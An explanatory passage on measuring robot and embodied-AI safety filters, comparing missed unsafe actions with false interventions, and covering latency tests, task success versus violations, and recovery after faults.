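| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions changed | 98 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe actions changed | 45 of 900 | 83 of 900 |
| Intervention rate | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Unsafe actions missed | 2% | 40% |
| False interventions | 5% | 9.2% |

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the average share of time steps in which the filter is active. This rate is the same for both filters, but it also depends on the situation. On the G1 with the wall switches, the same filter changed 8% of the operator's commands from one standing position and 27% from another. X-Safe intervened in 54% of time steps in simulation, compared with 23% for an earlier filter called RAIL, but completed more tasks and had fewer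 collisions.

A filter that misses fewer unsafe actions usually refuses more safe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) counts both errors by grouping recorded situations that the filter treats as the same. If a group contains both safe and unsafe cases, the filter must either miss the unsafe ones or refuse the safe ones. To miss none, it must refuse every group that contains an unsafe case. A report should therefore give both error rates at the same settings.

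The tester should report the number, severity and duration of violations. The tester should also report these figures for runs without an injected fault, as the forum reply recommends. If a robot touches an obstacle in 6% of normal runs and 8% of runs with a delayed sensor, the delay accounts for only 2 percentage points.

Tests of delay should cover the whole path from sensor reading to motor command, and the slowest cases matter more than the average. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests a filter for adaptive cruise control, reports that the policy and filter together take an average of 2.0 milliseconds per step, with a 95th percentile of 2.8 milliseconds. It states that these times apply only to the computer used in the test.

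Tests of a safety layer need to report both task success and safety violations. In Tian and colleagues' tests, 82 runs completed their task despite a safety violation. In one example, an arm released an object before the other arm was ready to take it. Tests also need a separate count of runs that neither succeed nor break a rule, such as timeouts, because an operator may switch off a filter that causes too many of them.

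Recovery is the measure these studies most often leave out. A useful report gives the time from the end of a fault to normal operation and the share of cases in which a person had to help. By that measure, the G1's 61-second freeze and X-Safe's endless loops both count as failures, even though neither caused a collision.
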